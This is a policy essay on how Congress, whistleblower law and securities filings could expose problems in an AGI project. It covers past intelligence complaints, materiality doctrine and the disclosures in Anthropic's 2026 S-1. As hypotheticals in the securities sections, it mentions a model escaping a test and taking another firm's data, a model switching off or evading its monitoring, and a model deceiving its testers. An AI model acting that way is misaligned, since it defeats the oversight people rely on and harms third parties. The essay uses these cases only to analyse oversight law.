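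A separate statute covers FBI employees. In October 2026 Jill Fields, a former FBI analyst, used it to tell two senators that senior officials had ordered investigations of people for protesting against immigration raids. According to the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026), she had first complained internally and suffered reprisals that forced her out.

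### How an "urgent concern" reaches Congress

In 1998 Congress gave intelligence employees and contractors their own procedure for reporting to the House and Senate intelligence committees. They can use it only for an "urgent concern". The current definition covers a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about policy.

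1. The employee gives a written complaint to the inspector general of the intelligence community, who oversees matters across the agencies.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the committees.
4. If it does not, the employee may still approach the committees, but must first tell the inspector general and obtain the director's instructions on doing so securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions.

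Few people use this route. Christopher Fox, the current inspector general, told a House committee that his office had received 52 such complaints in five fiscal years (Fox (2026), in *Statement for the Record*). The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) covers seven that arrived between October 2025 and March 2026, none of which went on to Congress. Three did not meet the definition, two came from people not entitled to use the procedure, one complainant withdrew, and one case was still open.

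Fourteen days can also be too short. In January 2026 Fox received a complaint about an agency's investigation of employees in the director's office. His staff asked that agency's own inspector general about any related reviews. The office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had started a review of the same matter eight days earlier. Fox had to decide by the deadline without being confident that he had the evidence. He was asking Congress for more powers, so he had reason to stress the obstruction, but an inquiry into a restricted AI project would depend on the same kind of cooperation.

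Intelligence employees had no specific protection against reprisal until a 2012 presidential directive, which Congress wrote into law for fiscal 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (2018). These employees cannot take their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board. An employee must first complain within her own agency. If that fails, she can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review her case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency head.

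The Intelligence Community Inspector General closed three requests for panels in the six months to March 2026 and was still considering 28. The office also finished six investigations of alleged reprisal and partly upheld one. The figures do not show whether so few were upheld because most complaints were unfounded or because reprisal is hard to prove. The process is slow, since four of the six investigations had case numbers from 2023.

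### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate Joe Biden, Trump's political rival. The employee had heard about the call from White House officials. Michael Atkinson, then the inspector general, found some signs that the employee was politically biased but judged the complaint urgent and credible. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on August 26, fourteen days later.

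Maguire did not forward it to Congress within seven days. His office had asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether he had to, and its lawyers answered on September 3 that he did not. They reasoned in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) that the president does not belong to the intelligence community and a diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity, so the complaint was not an urgent concern and the seven-day deadline never applied. The lawyers said that such allegations should go to the Justice Department, which already had this one.

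The complaint stalled at the third step. It eventually reached the committees because Atkinson told them on September 9 that it existed, without revealing its contents. The House committee issued a subpoena, and reporters found out that the complaint concerned the president. The administration gave it to the committees on September 25, 44 days after the employee filed it, and it became public the next day. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

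Atkinson's judgement is still disputed. In a 2026 statement, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence accused him of relying on second-hand evidence and biased witnesses.

Congress later changed the rule that had allowed the delay. A law for fiscal 2022 gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022). The law does not settle a constitutional objection that the Office of Legal Counsel also mentioned. Justice Department lawyers have long doubted that Congress can require officials to hand over classified information against the president's wishes.

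### The complaint that waited for instructions

The next big dispute arose at the fourth step. In spring 2025 an intelligence employee complained about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. The complaint alleged that, for political purposes, someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department.

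The inspector general at the time, Tamara Johnson, decided on June 4 that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not tell whether they were credible. On June 9, after seeing new evidence, she found that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still could not judge the second. Neither finding removed the employee's right to approach the committees. The employee had asked for the director's instructions on June 6, and the inspector general's office repeated the request at least monthly. Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the employee's lawyers, gives these dates.

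The director's office said the complaint contained so many classified details that it needed a long review. Gabbard wrote that she had thought the matter was closed after the finding in June, and learned only in December that she still had to act (Newsday). The requests had gone to her office's acting general counsel, who she said never told her about them.

Gabbard approved delivery of the complaint on January 30, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*. Three days later, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the complaint existed. The Gang of Eight then read a heavily redacted copy. They had to return it and could not take notes. The Republican chairs of both intelligence committees rejected the allegations (Klepper 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time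 it took*). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the law had required delivery within 21 days. That figure adds the 14-day and seven-day limits together, but the inspector general's published chart of the procedure applies the seven-day limit only to complaints that appear credible.

The eight leaders also asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint. Gabbard's office refused to give them an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some information from Congress. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) called this unprecedented for such a report. By February 24 the employee still had no instructions for meeting the committees, and no later resolution is publicly known.

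Whether or not the complaint had merit, the procedure let the person accused control a step that had no deadline. An engineer who accused the director of misusing an AGI system could face the same wait. The 2022 reform would not help her, because it concerns who decides whether a complaint is urgent.

### Contractors

Many people on a government AGI project would not be federal employees. Companies and universities run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, for example, and the Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover their staff.

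The defence authorization act for fiscal 2013 gave many contractors' employees similar protection. Outside the Pentagon and NASA, this began as a pilot programme, which Congress made permanent in 2016. The act protects reports of gross mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority and lawbreaking connected with a federal contract, and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The engineer can report to Congress, an inspector general, the officials who manage the contract, law enforcement or the managers in her company who handle misconduct. The act does not protect her if she goes to the press. If her employer punishes her, the agency's inspector general investigates and the agency head can order the company to reinstate her. If the agency refuses or takes too long, she can sue the company.

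These protections do not apply to contractors' work for intelligence agencies, or to disclosures about what those agencies do. Congress extended protection against reprisal to intelligence contractors in 2018, but some people may still be covered by neither system. In one of the seven recent cases, someone alleged that a defence contractor had used top-secret material to make products for sale to foreign militaries. The Intelligence Community Inspector General found that the complainant could not use the urgent-concern procedure because their employer was neither part of the intelligence community nor one of its contractors. The office passed the allegation to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. An engineer working for the Pentagon who noticed the NSA misusing a shared model could likewise have no access to the intelligence committees' procedure and no protection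 under the 2013 act.

### Giving secrets to the press

If every official route fails, the engineer may think of calling a reporter, but giving a reporter classified material would usually be a crime. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it an offence to pass information about national defence to someone not entitled to have it, if the person passing it has reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. The maximum sentence is ten years for each count. A separate law covers secrets about intercepted communications and codes.

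To convict someone of leaking defense secrets, the government does not have to show that they wanted to cause harm. Samuel Morison, a navy analyst, gave satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to a magazine in 1984 and said the public ought to know about the Soviet naval build-up. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1988. Defendants can argue that the information was already public or could not hurt the country, but courts have not accepted the argument that the public needed to know it. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in prison in 2018 for sending a news site a report on Russian attempts to hack US election systems.

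The argument for a strict rule is that one employee rarely knows enough to judge how much harm a disclosure will do, and nobody can take it back. But the rule also protects officials who classify evidence of their own misconduct, even though the executive order on classification forbids them to do so. An employee who exposes that evidence still risks prison unless someone inside the government declassifies it.

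Leaks may be more likely when reporting channels are blocked. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that half of the whistleblowers it studied made their first report outside their organisation, and more than 80% made their last report outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Its cases come from lists of famous whistleblowers, so people who reported quietly or gave up are largely missing.

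### Would these laws cover an AGI project?

Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that it is unclear how far existing law would protect staff on a government AGI project. She suggests a "dissent channel" through which employees and contractors could challenge technical decisions. Her main model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the objection. Objectors could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them, and they could appeal. But the Office of Special Counsel says it is "untested" whether the law protects people who use such channels, so Hastings-Woodhouse supports amending both the Whistleblower Protection Act and the 2013 act to cover dissent channels.

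She also doubts that staff could show a "substantial and specific danger" when experts disagree about the likelihood and timing of an AI catastrophe. The law is a little more generous than this suggests, since staff need only reasonably believe that such a danger exists. But in a 2010 ruling on a police chief who had warned of understaffing in national parks, an appeals court said that judges should consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. A 2% chance of disaster at an unknown date might fail on likelihood and timing. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

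That wording would fit AI risk much better. But unless Congress also changed the intelligence laws, it would not help staff at the NSA or the CIA, where a classified AGI project might well be located.

Wider protection could also spread dangerous information. The best evidence that a model is unsafe might be a working method for getting past its safeguards, or instructions it gave for making a pathogen. Every extra person who receives that evidence could leak it or lose it to a hacker, and a sincere employee can misjudge what is safe to share. Gabbard's general counsel gave a similar warning about the 2025 complaint, telling the employee's lawyers that they or their client could break the law by "divulging or mishandling classified information" (The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard Whistleblower Hits Her With Ultimatum Over Secret Complaint*). Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges a related worry,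 that someone could sabotage the project while claiming to act for safety.

Congress could address much of this by protecting reports of more kinds of concern while still limiting who may hear the secret parts. It would also need to provide cleared recipients who understand AI and set a deadline for any security instructions. The engineer could also begin with a summary. According to Whistleblower Aid, the employee in the 2025 case first filed a single page without the most restricted material and supplied the evidence when investigators asked for it, although Gabbard's office disputed this. A complaint about abuse of power would often require even less technical detail. To report that an official was using the model against political opponents, the engineer would have to identify the official and the targets, but not explain how the model works.

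## What securities law makes a company disclose, and when

FOIA, congressional briefings and inspectors general cover a private company only through its dealings with the government. For information about the rest of its business, the public depends mainly on securities law, which is meant for investors. A company close to AGI would have to disclose that work only where it affected the value of the company's shares or fell under a specific SEC rule.

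### What brings a company under the rules

A company must start reporting to the SEC if it sells shares to the public in a registered offering, lists its securities on a national exchange, or has too many shareholders. The shareholder test applies at the end of each financial year to companies with more than $10 million in assets. The limit is 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not "accredited investors" (people and institutions the SEC considers rich or expert enough to protect themselves). A company that reaches either limit has 120 days to register.

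Before 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind, which helped push Google and Facebook to go public. The present limit is easy for an AI developer to avoid. "Holders of record" means names on the company's books, so a fund normally counts once, however many people have invested in it. The count also generally leaves out shares that employees received as pay, according to the law firm Ward and Smith's guide, *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers*. A developer that sold $500 million of shares to each of 60 funds and gave shares to 5,000 employees would have raised $30 billion with only 60 holders of record.

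Regulation D, a set of SEC rules on private sales, lets companies raise unlimited sums from accredited investors without registering. The company files a short notice that gives the amount and names its directors and executives, but includes no financial statements. OpenAI announced a $40 billion private round in March 2025, and Anthropic announced a $30 billion one in February 2026. Large investors can negotiate for detailed information, but they usually have to keep it confidential.

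Going public is therefore normally a choice for a large developer. Cooley GO's *What is the 500 stockholder rule* explains that companies generally begin filing only once they decide the benefits outweigh the costs. A developer that expected awkward questions could stay private for as long as private investors kept funding it. The SEC may soon make staying private easier, since on September 30, 2026 it held a meeting on proposals to open private markets to more small investors (Newsroom America (2026)). A company can also stop reporting, generally once it has fewer than 300 holders of record. Twitter did so after Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

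### What the filings contain

| Filing | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Form S-1 | Before the first public sale of shares | Business, risks, audited accounts, planned use of the money, executives' pay, large shareholders, deals with insiders, important contracts |
| Form 10-K | Yearly, within 60 days of year-end for the largest companies and 90 for the smallest | Business, risks, audited accounts, lawsuits, cybersecurity, managers' discussion of results |
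| Form 10-Q | After each of the first three quarters, within 40 or 45 days | Unaudited accounts, managers' discussion, changes in risks and lawsuits |
| Form 8-K | Usually within four business days of a listed event | The event, such as a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, a new chief executive or a material cyberattack |

The public may not see a company's S-1 until 15 days before the company starts marketing its shares to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft, and its shares began trading on November 19. The SEC publishes its written questions about the draft at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so its questions to Anthropic should not appear before mid-December.

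The managers' discussion is the part of a 10-K or 10-Q most likely to mention unreleased AI. It must cover known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect sales or income. If a developer knew that its next model kept failing safety tests and would probably miss its launch date, this rule could require it to disclose this. The risk section is often less informative. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Many of the passages were generic or did not detail what the company was doing about the risk.

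None of the events that trigger an 8-K is specific to AI, so a company need not file one just because it has trained a system that outperforms its own researchers or because a model has escaped a test. Companies must also file important contracts as exhibits, but they can leave out a contract made in the ordinary course of business unless their business substantially depends on it. A developer would probably have to file the agreement that supplied most of its computing power, but it might never disclose a small contract giving an intelligence agency early access to its models.

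On May 5, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies replace quarterly reports with a single half-year report on a new Form 10-S. The annual report would cover the second half, according to Mondaq's *SEC proposes optional semiannual reporting on new Form 10-S*. A setback in January that did not require an 8-K could then go unreported until after June, instead of appearing by mid-May as it would under the present rules. The change was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the change's benefits and understated its harms. The SEC has also proposed applying the full reporting rules to fewer companies, and in November it proposed reducing what companies must disclose about executives' pay (Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay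 Disclosures*).

### Materiality

Many of these requirements apply only to "material" facts. The Supreme Court defined the term in 1976 in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a dispute over what shareholders should have been told before voting on the sale of their company. An omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have considered it important in deciding how to vote. In the Court's other wording, disclosing the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test that covered any fact a shareholder *might* find important, because it feared that companies would overwhelm shareholders with trivial information.

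That definition is hard to apply to something that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them, and investors who sold their shares before the merger sued. The company argued that talks became material only once the parties had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on a balance between its probability and its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". A merger is so important to a small company that talks about one can be material even when the merger is unlikely.

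The same balance applies to an AI accident. Suppose a model breaks out of an internal test and copies customer data from another firm. Nobody outside the developer knows yet. The developer's lawyers estimate a 20% chance that the accident will lead to lawsuits and lost business costing $500 million. The table compares two companies that have had this accident.

| | Small laboratory | Trillion-dollar group |
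|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $1 billion | $2 trillion |
| Cost if things go badly | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected cost (20% of $500 million) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected cost as a share of value | 10% | 0.005% |
| Full cost as a share of value | 50% | 0.025% |

The laboratory would find it very hard to argue that a one-in-five chance of losing half its value was unimportant to investors, but the group could easily argue that the same dollar risk was unimportant to its own. An accident would need an expected cost of $200 billion, 2,000 times as much, to matter equally to the group's shareholders.

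Courts do not decide materiality by arithmetic alone. In 1999 the SEC's staff warned companies not to rely solely on a common rule of thumb that errors in accounts below 5% are immaterial, since a small error can hide a crime or a failing division. Information may also be material even if the share price does not move when it comes out, judging by a report of a November 2026 appeals court ruling listed by Columbia Law School (2026). If the group's accident carried a 1% chance that the government would suspend its best models and wipe out a fifth of its value, the expected loss would rise by $4 billion. That is only 0.2% of the group's value, but a court might give more weight to the possible loss of $400 billion.

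Harm to other people is material only if it also hurts the company, through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. A danger to the public might not be material if nobody could hold the developer responsible for it.

### Too big to disclose

Law professor George Georgiev (2017) argues in *Too Big to Disclose* that this is a structural flaw, because the materiality threshold rises with a company's size and so lets the largest companies lawfully leave out matters that are huge in absolute terms. Microsoft agreed to buy Skype for $8.5 billion in 2011, its largest deal until then, and filed neither the agreement nor its key terms. Over ten years it bought 76 private companies without disclosing any of the acquisition agreements, including those for two deals that led to $13 billion in write-offs. Google's report for 2015 gave total research spending of $12.3 billion but did not break it down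 by project.

Georgiev identifies two harms. Investors and directors find it harder to spot waste or fraud, and large companies gain an advantage because smaller competitors have to reveal similar projects. Both apply to AI. A separately listed laboratory has to explain a training programme that a conglomerate can fold into its total research budget.

Rules on "segments", the business lines for which a company must report separate figures, give only limited help with this problem because they follow how the top decision-maker, usually the chief executive, reviews the business. Georgiev (2026), in *Disclosure as a Corporate Governance Tool*, warns that companies may be tempted to keep the chief executive from overseeing a line of business to avoid reporting on it. This would be bad management, and dangerous if that line of business were building AGI.

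Georgiev would add fixed dollar thresholds, so that companies of any size would have to disclose a sufficiently large contract, lawsuit or project. The SEC already has some, such as the $120,000 threshold above which companies must report most deals with directors and other insiders. Critics object that more rules would raise costs and give investors more detail than they can absorb. Georgiev replies that there is little evidence of such overload, and that many of the costs companies complain of come from losing an advantage over competitors or suppliers, who gain what the company loses.

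His proposal would make companies disclose more about money and agreements. It would do less to reveal safety problems, because a model's deception of its testers has no dollar value. To cover those problems, the SEC would need thresholds based on events, like the incident definitions in California's SB 53.

### False statements and silence

No general rule requires a company to disclose every material fact. Lee (2021) stresses in *SEC Commissioner Lee Speaks on Myths and Misconceptions about Materiality* that omitting one is unlawful only if the company had a duty to disclose it. The duty can come from a specific SEC requirement or from the company's earlier statements, and it also arises when the company trades in its own shares. A developer that secretly reached AGI could not lawfully buy back shares from investors who did not know, but it might be able to keep quiet for some time if neither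 it nor its insiders traded the shares.

The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids lies and half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities. It also applies to unlisted companies. Investors who sue under it must show, among other things, that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court limited investors' ability to sue over what a company leaves out. Macquarie owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulphur, and its offering documents did not discuss a 0.5% cap on sulphur in ships' fuel that a United Nations agency had adopted. When the company later announced that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell 41%. All nine justices held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a "pure omission", even of something that SEC rules required the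 company to report. To sue under that provision, they must show that the omission made a statement misleading. The SEC can still punish the omission itself.

Suppose a listed developer discovers that its best model has been switching off its monitoring. If its next quarterly report doesn't mention this, investors probably cannot sue under that rule. If the report describes the monitoring as reliable, they probably can. A warning that a model *might* one day evade monitoring could also be a half-truth, since one already has. Alphabet faced a similar problem after Google found a bug in 2018 that had exposed users' private data on Google+. Alphabet's next two quarterly reports did not mention the bug and told investors that the company's risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let a lawsuit over those reports proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled it for $350 million. The case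 shows that size does not always protect a very large company from such lawsuits, but it also gives lawyers a reason to advise saying as little as possible about safety.

The rules for a registration statement are stricter. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the newly registered shares can sue if the document contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it had to include, and they do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot. This gives everyone involved a strong reason to ask hard questions before the sale. The document has to be accurate only as of the date it takes effect, so if a model gains a dangerous ability six months later, the weaker rules apply.

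The Supreme Court may soon narrow Section 11 as well. On November 13, 2026 it agreed to hear an appeal by Robinhood, a share-trading app that went public in July 2021. Investors say the company did not disclose that a boom in fashionable shares and cryptocurrency had already faded (Chung, 2026, *US Supreme Court to consider lawsuit over Robinhood’s 2021 IPO*). Robinhood says it warned them about a downturn, and that the ruling against it would force companies to give investors too much trivial information. The Trump administration supports Robinhood. The question is whether investors can sue when a company going public withholds unfavourable financial figures that are not yet ready to publish (Law360, *Justices To Hear Robinhood Suit On Pre-IPO Financial Data*). A decision should come by the end of June 2027. If Robinhood wins, an AI developer might cite the ruling to defend leaving unfinished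 safety tests out of its S-1, although test results are not financial data.

### Lawful ways to keep information out

When a company files a contract, it may black out terms that are not material and that it treats as private. Since 2019 it has not needed the SEC's advance permission. It marks the gaps, and SEC staff can ask for the full text. The SEC also used to require that disclosure be likely to cause competitive harm, but dropped that condition after the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* decision on Exemption 4 of FOIA. Companies routinely redact contracts this way. The ban on hiding material terms again constrains a small company more than a large one.

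Delays to cyberattack reports are much rarer. A company normally has four business days to file an 8-K after deciding that an attack on its systems was material. The attorney general can postpone the filing by 30 days if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, then by another 30, and in extraordinary cases by a final 60. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC. AT&T was the first company known to have used the procedure. It learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers, and it told the public 84 days later, after the Justice Department twice approved a delay. F5, which makes networking equipment, took 67 days in 2025 to announce that government-backed hackers had been inside its systems. If someone stole the weights of an AGI system from a listed company, the public might not hear of it for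 four months. The filing requirement covers attacks on the company's own systems, so it may not apply when a developer's model breaks into someone else's.

Companies must leave classified information out of their filings, under rules the SEC adopted in 1968. One version, the SEC's *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* (1968), requires a company to show the material to the responsible agency before filing and obtain a written statement for the SEC that the material is classified or that the agency is still deciding. Matching rules cover registration statements and periodic reports. This process prevents a company from withholding an embarrassing fact just by calling it secret, though the agency can still classify too much.

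Defence companies still disclose some financial results from classified work. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin announced $950 million in losses on a classified aeronautics programme. Investors learned roughly how badly the programme was going, but not what Lockheed was building. A listed developer with a classified AGI contract might likewise report a revenue figure without describing the system.

The most unusual exception concerns a company's own books. The *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977* requires companies that report to the SEC to keep accurate records and proper accounting controls, but it makes an exception for matters of national security. Without that exception, a company that disguised secret government work in its accounts, or hid it from its accountants, could break the law. The exception applies only if the head of a responsible agency gives the company a specific written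 directive under the president's authority. Each directive must set out the facts that justify it and expires after a year unless the agency head renews it. The agency must also send the congressional intelligence committees a yearly summary.

The exception covers only the duties on records and controls. A company with such a directive must still file its reports and may not lie to investors, but its auditors might be working from incomplete books. In May 2006 President George W. Bush gave the director of national intelligence authority to issue these directives. No directive is publicly known, so outsiders cannot tell how often agencies use the power, if they use it at all.

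### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent example shows how much a listed developer can withhold without using any of these exceptions. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

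The public got the same statement from Anthropic, which had been listed for just over two weeks, and OpenAI, which was still unlisted. The SEC's forms have no item for research discoveries as such. Anthropic would have to report the findings only if they materially affected something the forms do cover, such as its costs, legal risks or future sales. Both companies are hurrying to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, but the expense may well be immaterial for a company of Anthropic's size. Investors might care more about what the discovery implies for the strength of Anthropic's next model, or about the chance that the government will restrict its research.

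The findings could matter far more to other companies, such as banks and retailers that rely on internet cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Under securities law, whether a fact is material depends on its importance to the company that has to report it, so a discovery that affects thousands of businesses may be immaterial to the one that made it.

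Anthropic has published such work when it judged that doing so was safe. In July, before the company's listing, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Those attacks did not affect systems in use, but the December weaknesses do, which is a good reason to withhold the methods.

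An investor would also need the missing dates to know which rule applied. The companies made their discoveries "in recent months", and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. If Anthropic already knew of the weaknesses when its registration statement took effect, the stricter rule would apply, and a court could ask whether they were material and whether the form required Anthropic to disclose them. If it found them afterwards, that rule would not apply. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic left out anything it had to include. There may be a security reason to withhold the dates, because they could help an adversary estimate how quickly a similar model would find the same flaws.

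## What AI companies' filings have shown and left out

Anthropic made its registration statement public on October 26, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It was the first filed with the SEC by a company whose main business is training frontier models. The statement has about 240,000 words. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, reports that about 69,800 of them are "risk factors", where a company lists what could hurt its shareholders. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing.

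A long list of risks is weak evidence of candour. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a great many risks. They can be sued for leaving one out, but including an unnecessary one does them almost no harm.

Anthropic amended the document three times before it sold any shares, and the amendments contained some of the most important information.

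| Date | Document | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Form S-1 | Accounts to June 30, voting structure, risks |
| November 2 | Amendment 1 | Third-quarter results, total spending commitments, a warning that AI might soon be greatly speeding up the company's research |
| November 10 | Amendment 2 | A statement that the company had met its own threshold for such a speed-up |
| November 17 | Amendment 3 | 825 million shares on offer at $70 to $78 each |

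The final terms were 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

### Revenue and losses

Anthropic's S-1 showed that its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, revenue was $17 billion. That was 47% more than in the second quarter, when revenue had grown by 144%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

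The net losses are easy to misread. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.75 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss, which excludes financing effects, was $693 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the larger figure to convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

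Anthropic's third-quarter figures are unaudited, but they allow a rare check on leaked numbers. Before the company published them, Bloomberg had reported revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The amended filing reported $16.96 billion and 15%. The leaked revenue was within 1% of the filed figure, while the leaked margin was four percentage points too low, although the two margins may be defined differently. The public still depends on leaks for OpenAI's results.

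### How much computing has Anthropic promised to buy?

Published figures for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $80 billion to almost $900 billion. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) used the $80 billion figure in September, before the filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found at least $269 billion in the October version for Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone. Two days later, Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. Readers had to estimate the total themselves because Anthropic had left it blank.

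The company filled in the blank on November 2 with a figure of $895.4 billion. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this covers purchase commitments and leases signed through September 30 and afterward, spread over about two decades. "Substantially all" of it is for computing and infrastructure, so the figure for computing alone is slightly lower. The total equals more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It was still growing, since the commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two versions.

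Much of the money is for data centres dedicated to Anthropic, which should eventually replace expensive short-term rentals. Those rentals cost $5 billion in the third quarter and were the main reason the company fell back into an operating loss. These are some of the most useful numbers any developer has published for judging from outside how fast an AGI effort could grow. But a total does not show how the computing power will be split between serving customers and the company's own models and research.

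### Who controls Anthropic

The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out who controls the company. Through a jointly owned company, the seven founders hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Employees get shares that let them vote on a few specific matters. The main business partners hold shares that normally carry no vote.

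Public holders of Class A shares therefore cannot outvote the founders, even if they all vote together. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept the same voting terms.

The trust was already well known, but the founders' voting power was not. A few months earlier, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, had listed founder control and the trust's future status among the questions that only the S-1 could settle.

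### The research threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules, includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The policy's plans for this stage include recording critical development work and using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by insiders, both people and models.

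*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares how three versions of Anthropic's filing covered this subject. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It also removed a statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

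This may be the most important fact about AGI that any securities filing has revealed. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before the amendment, the company had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the report concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the whole company, but someone who read only the report would have come away with a very different impression.

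Strict liability for registration statements probably explains why the news came out this way. Anthropic was about to raise $81 billion and had good reason to correct a sentence it no longer believed, while updating a policy page was less urgent.

Outsiders still have few ways to check the determination. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The evaluator METR had seen an unredacted version of the company's August risk report and calculated that its figures implied a 1.97-fold speed-up, just short of a doubling. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing the forecasts for future models, the most important evidence for a decision based on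 expectations.

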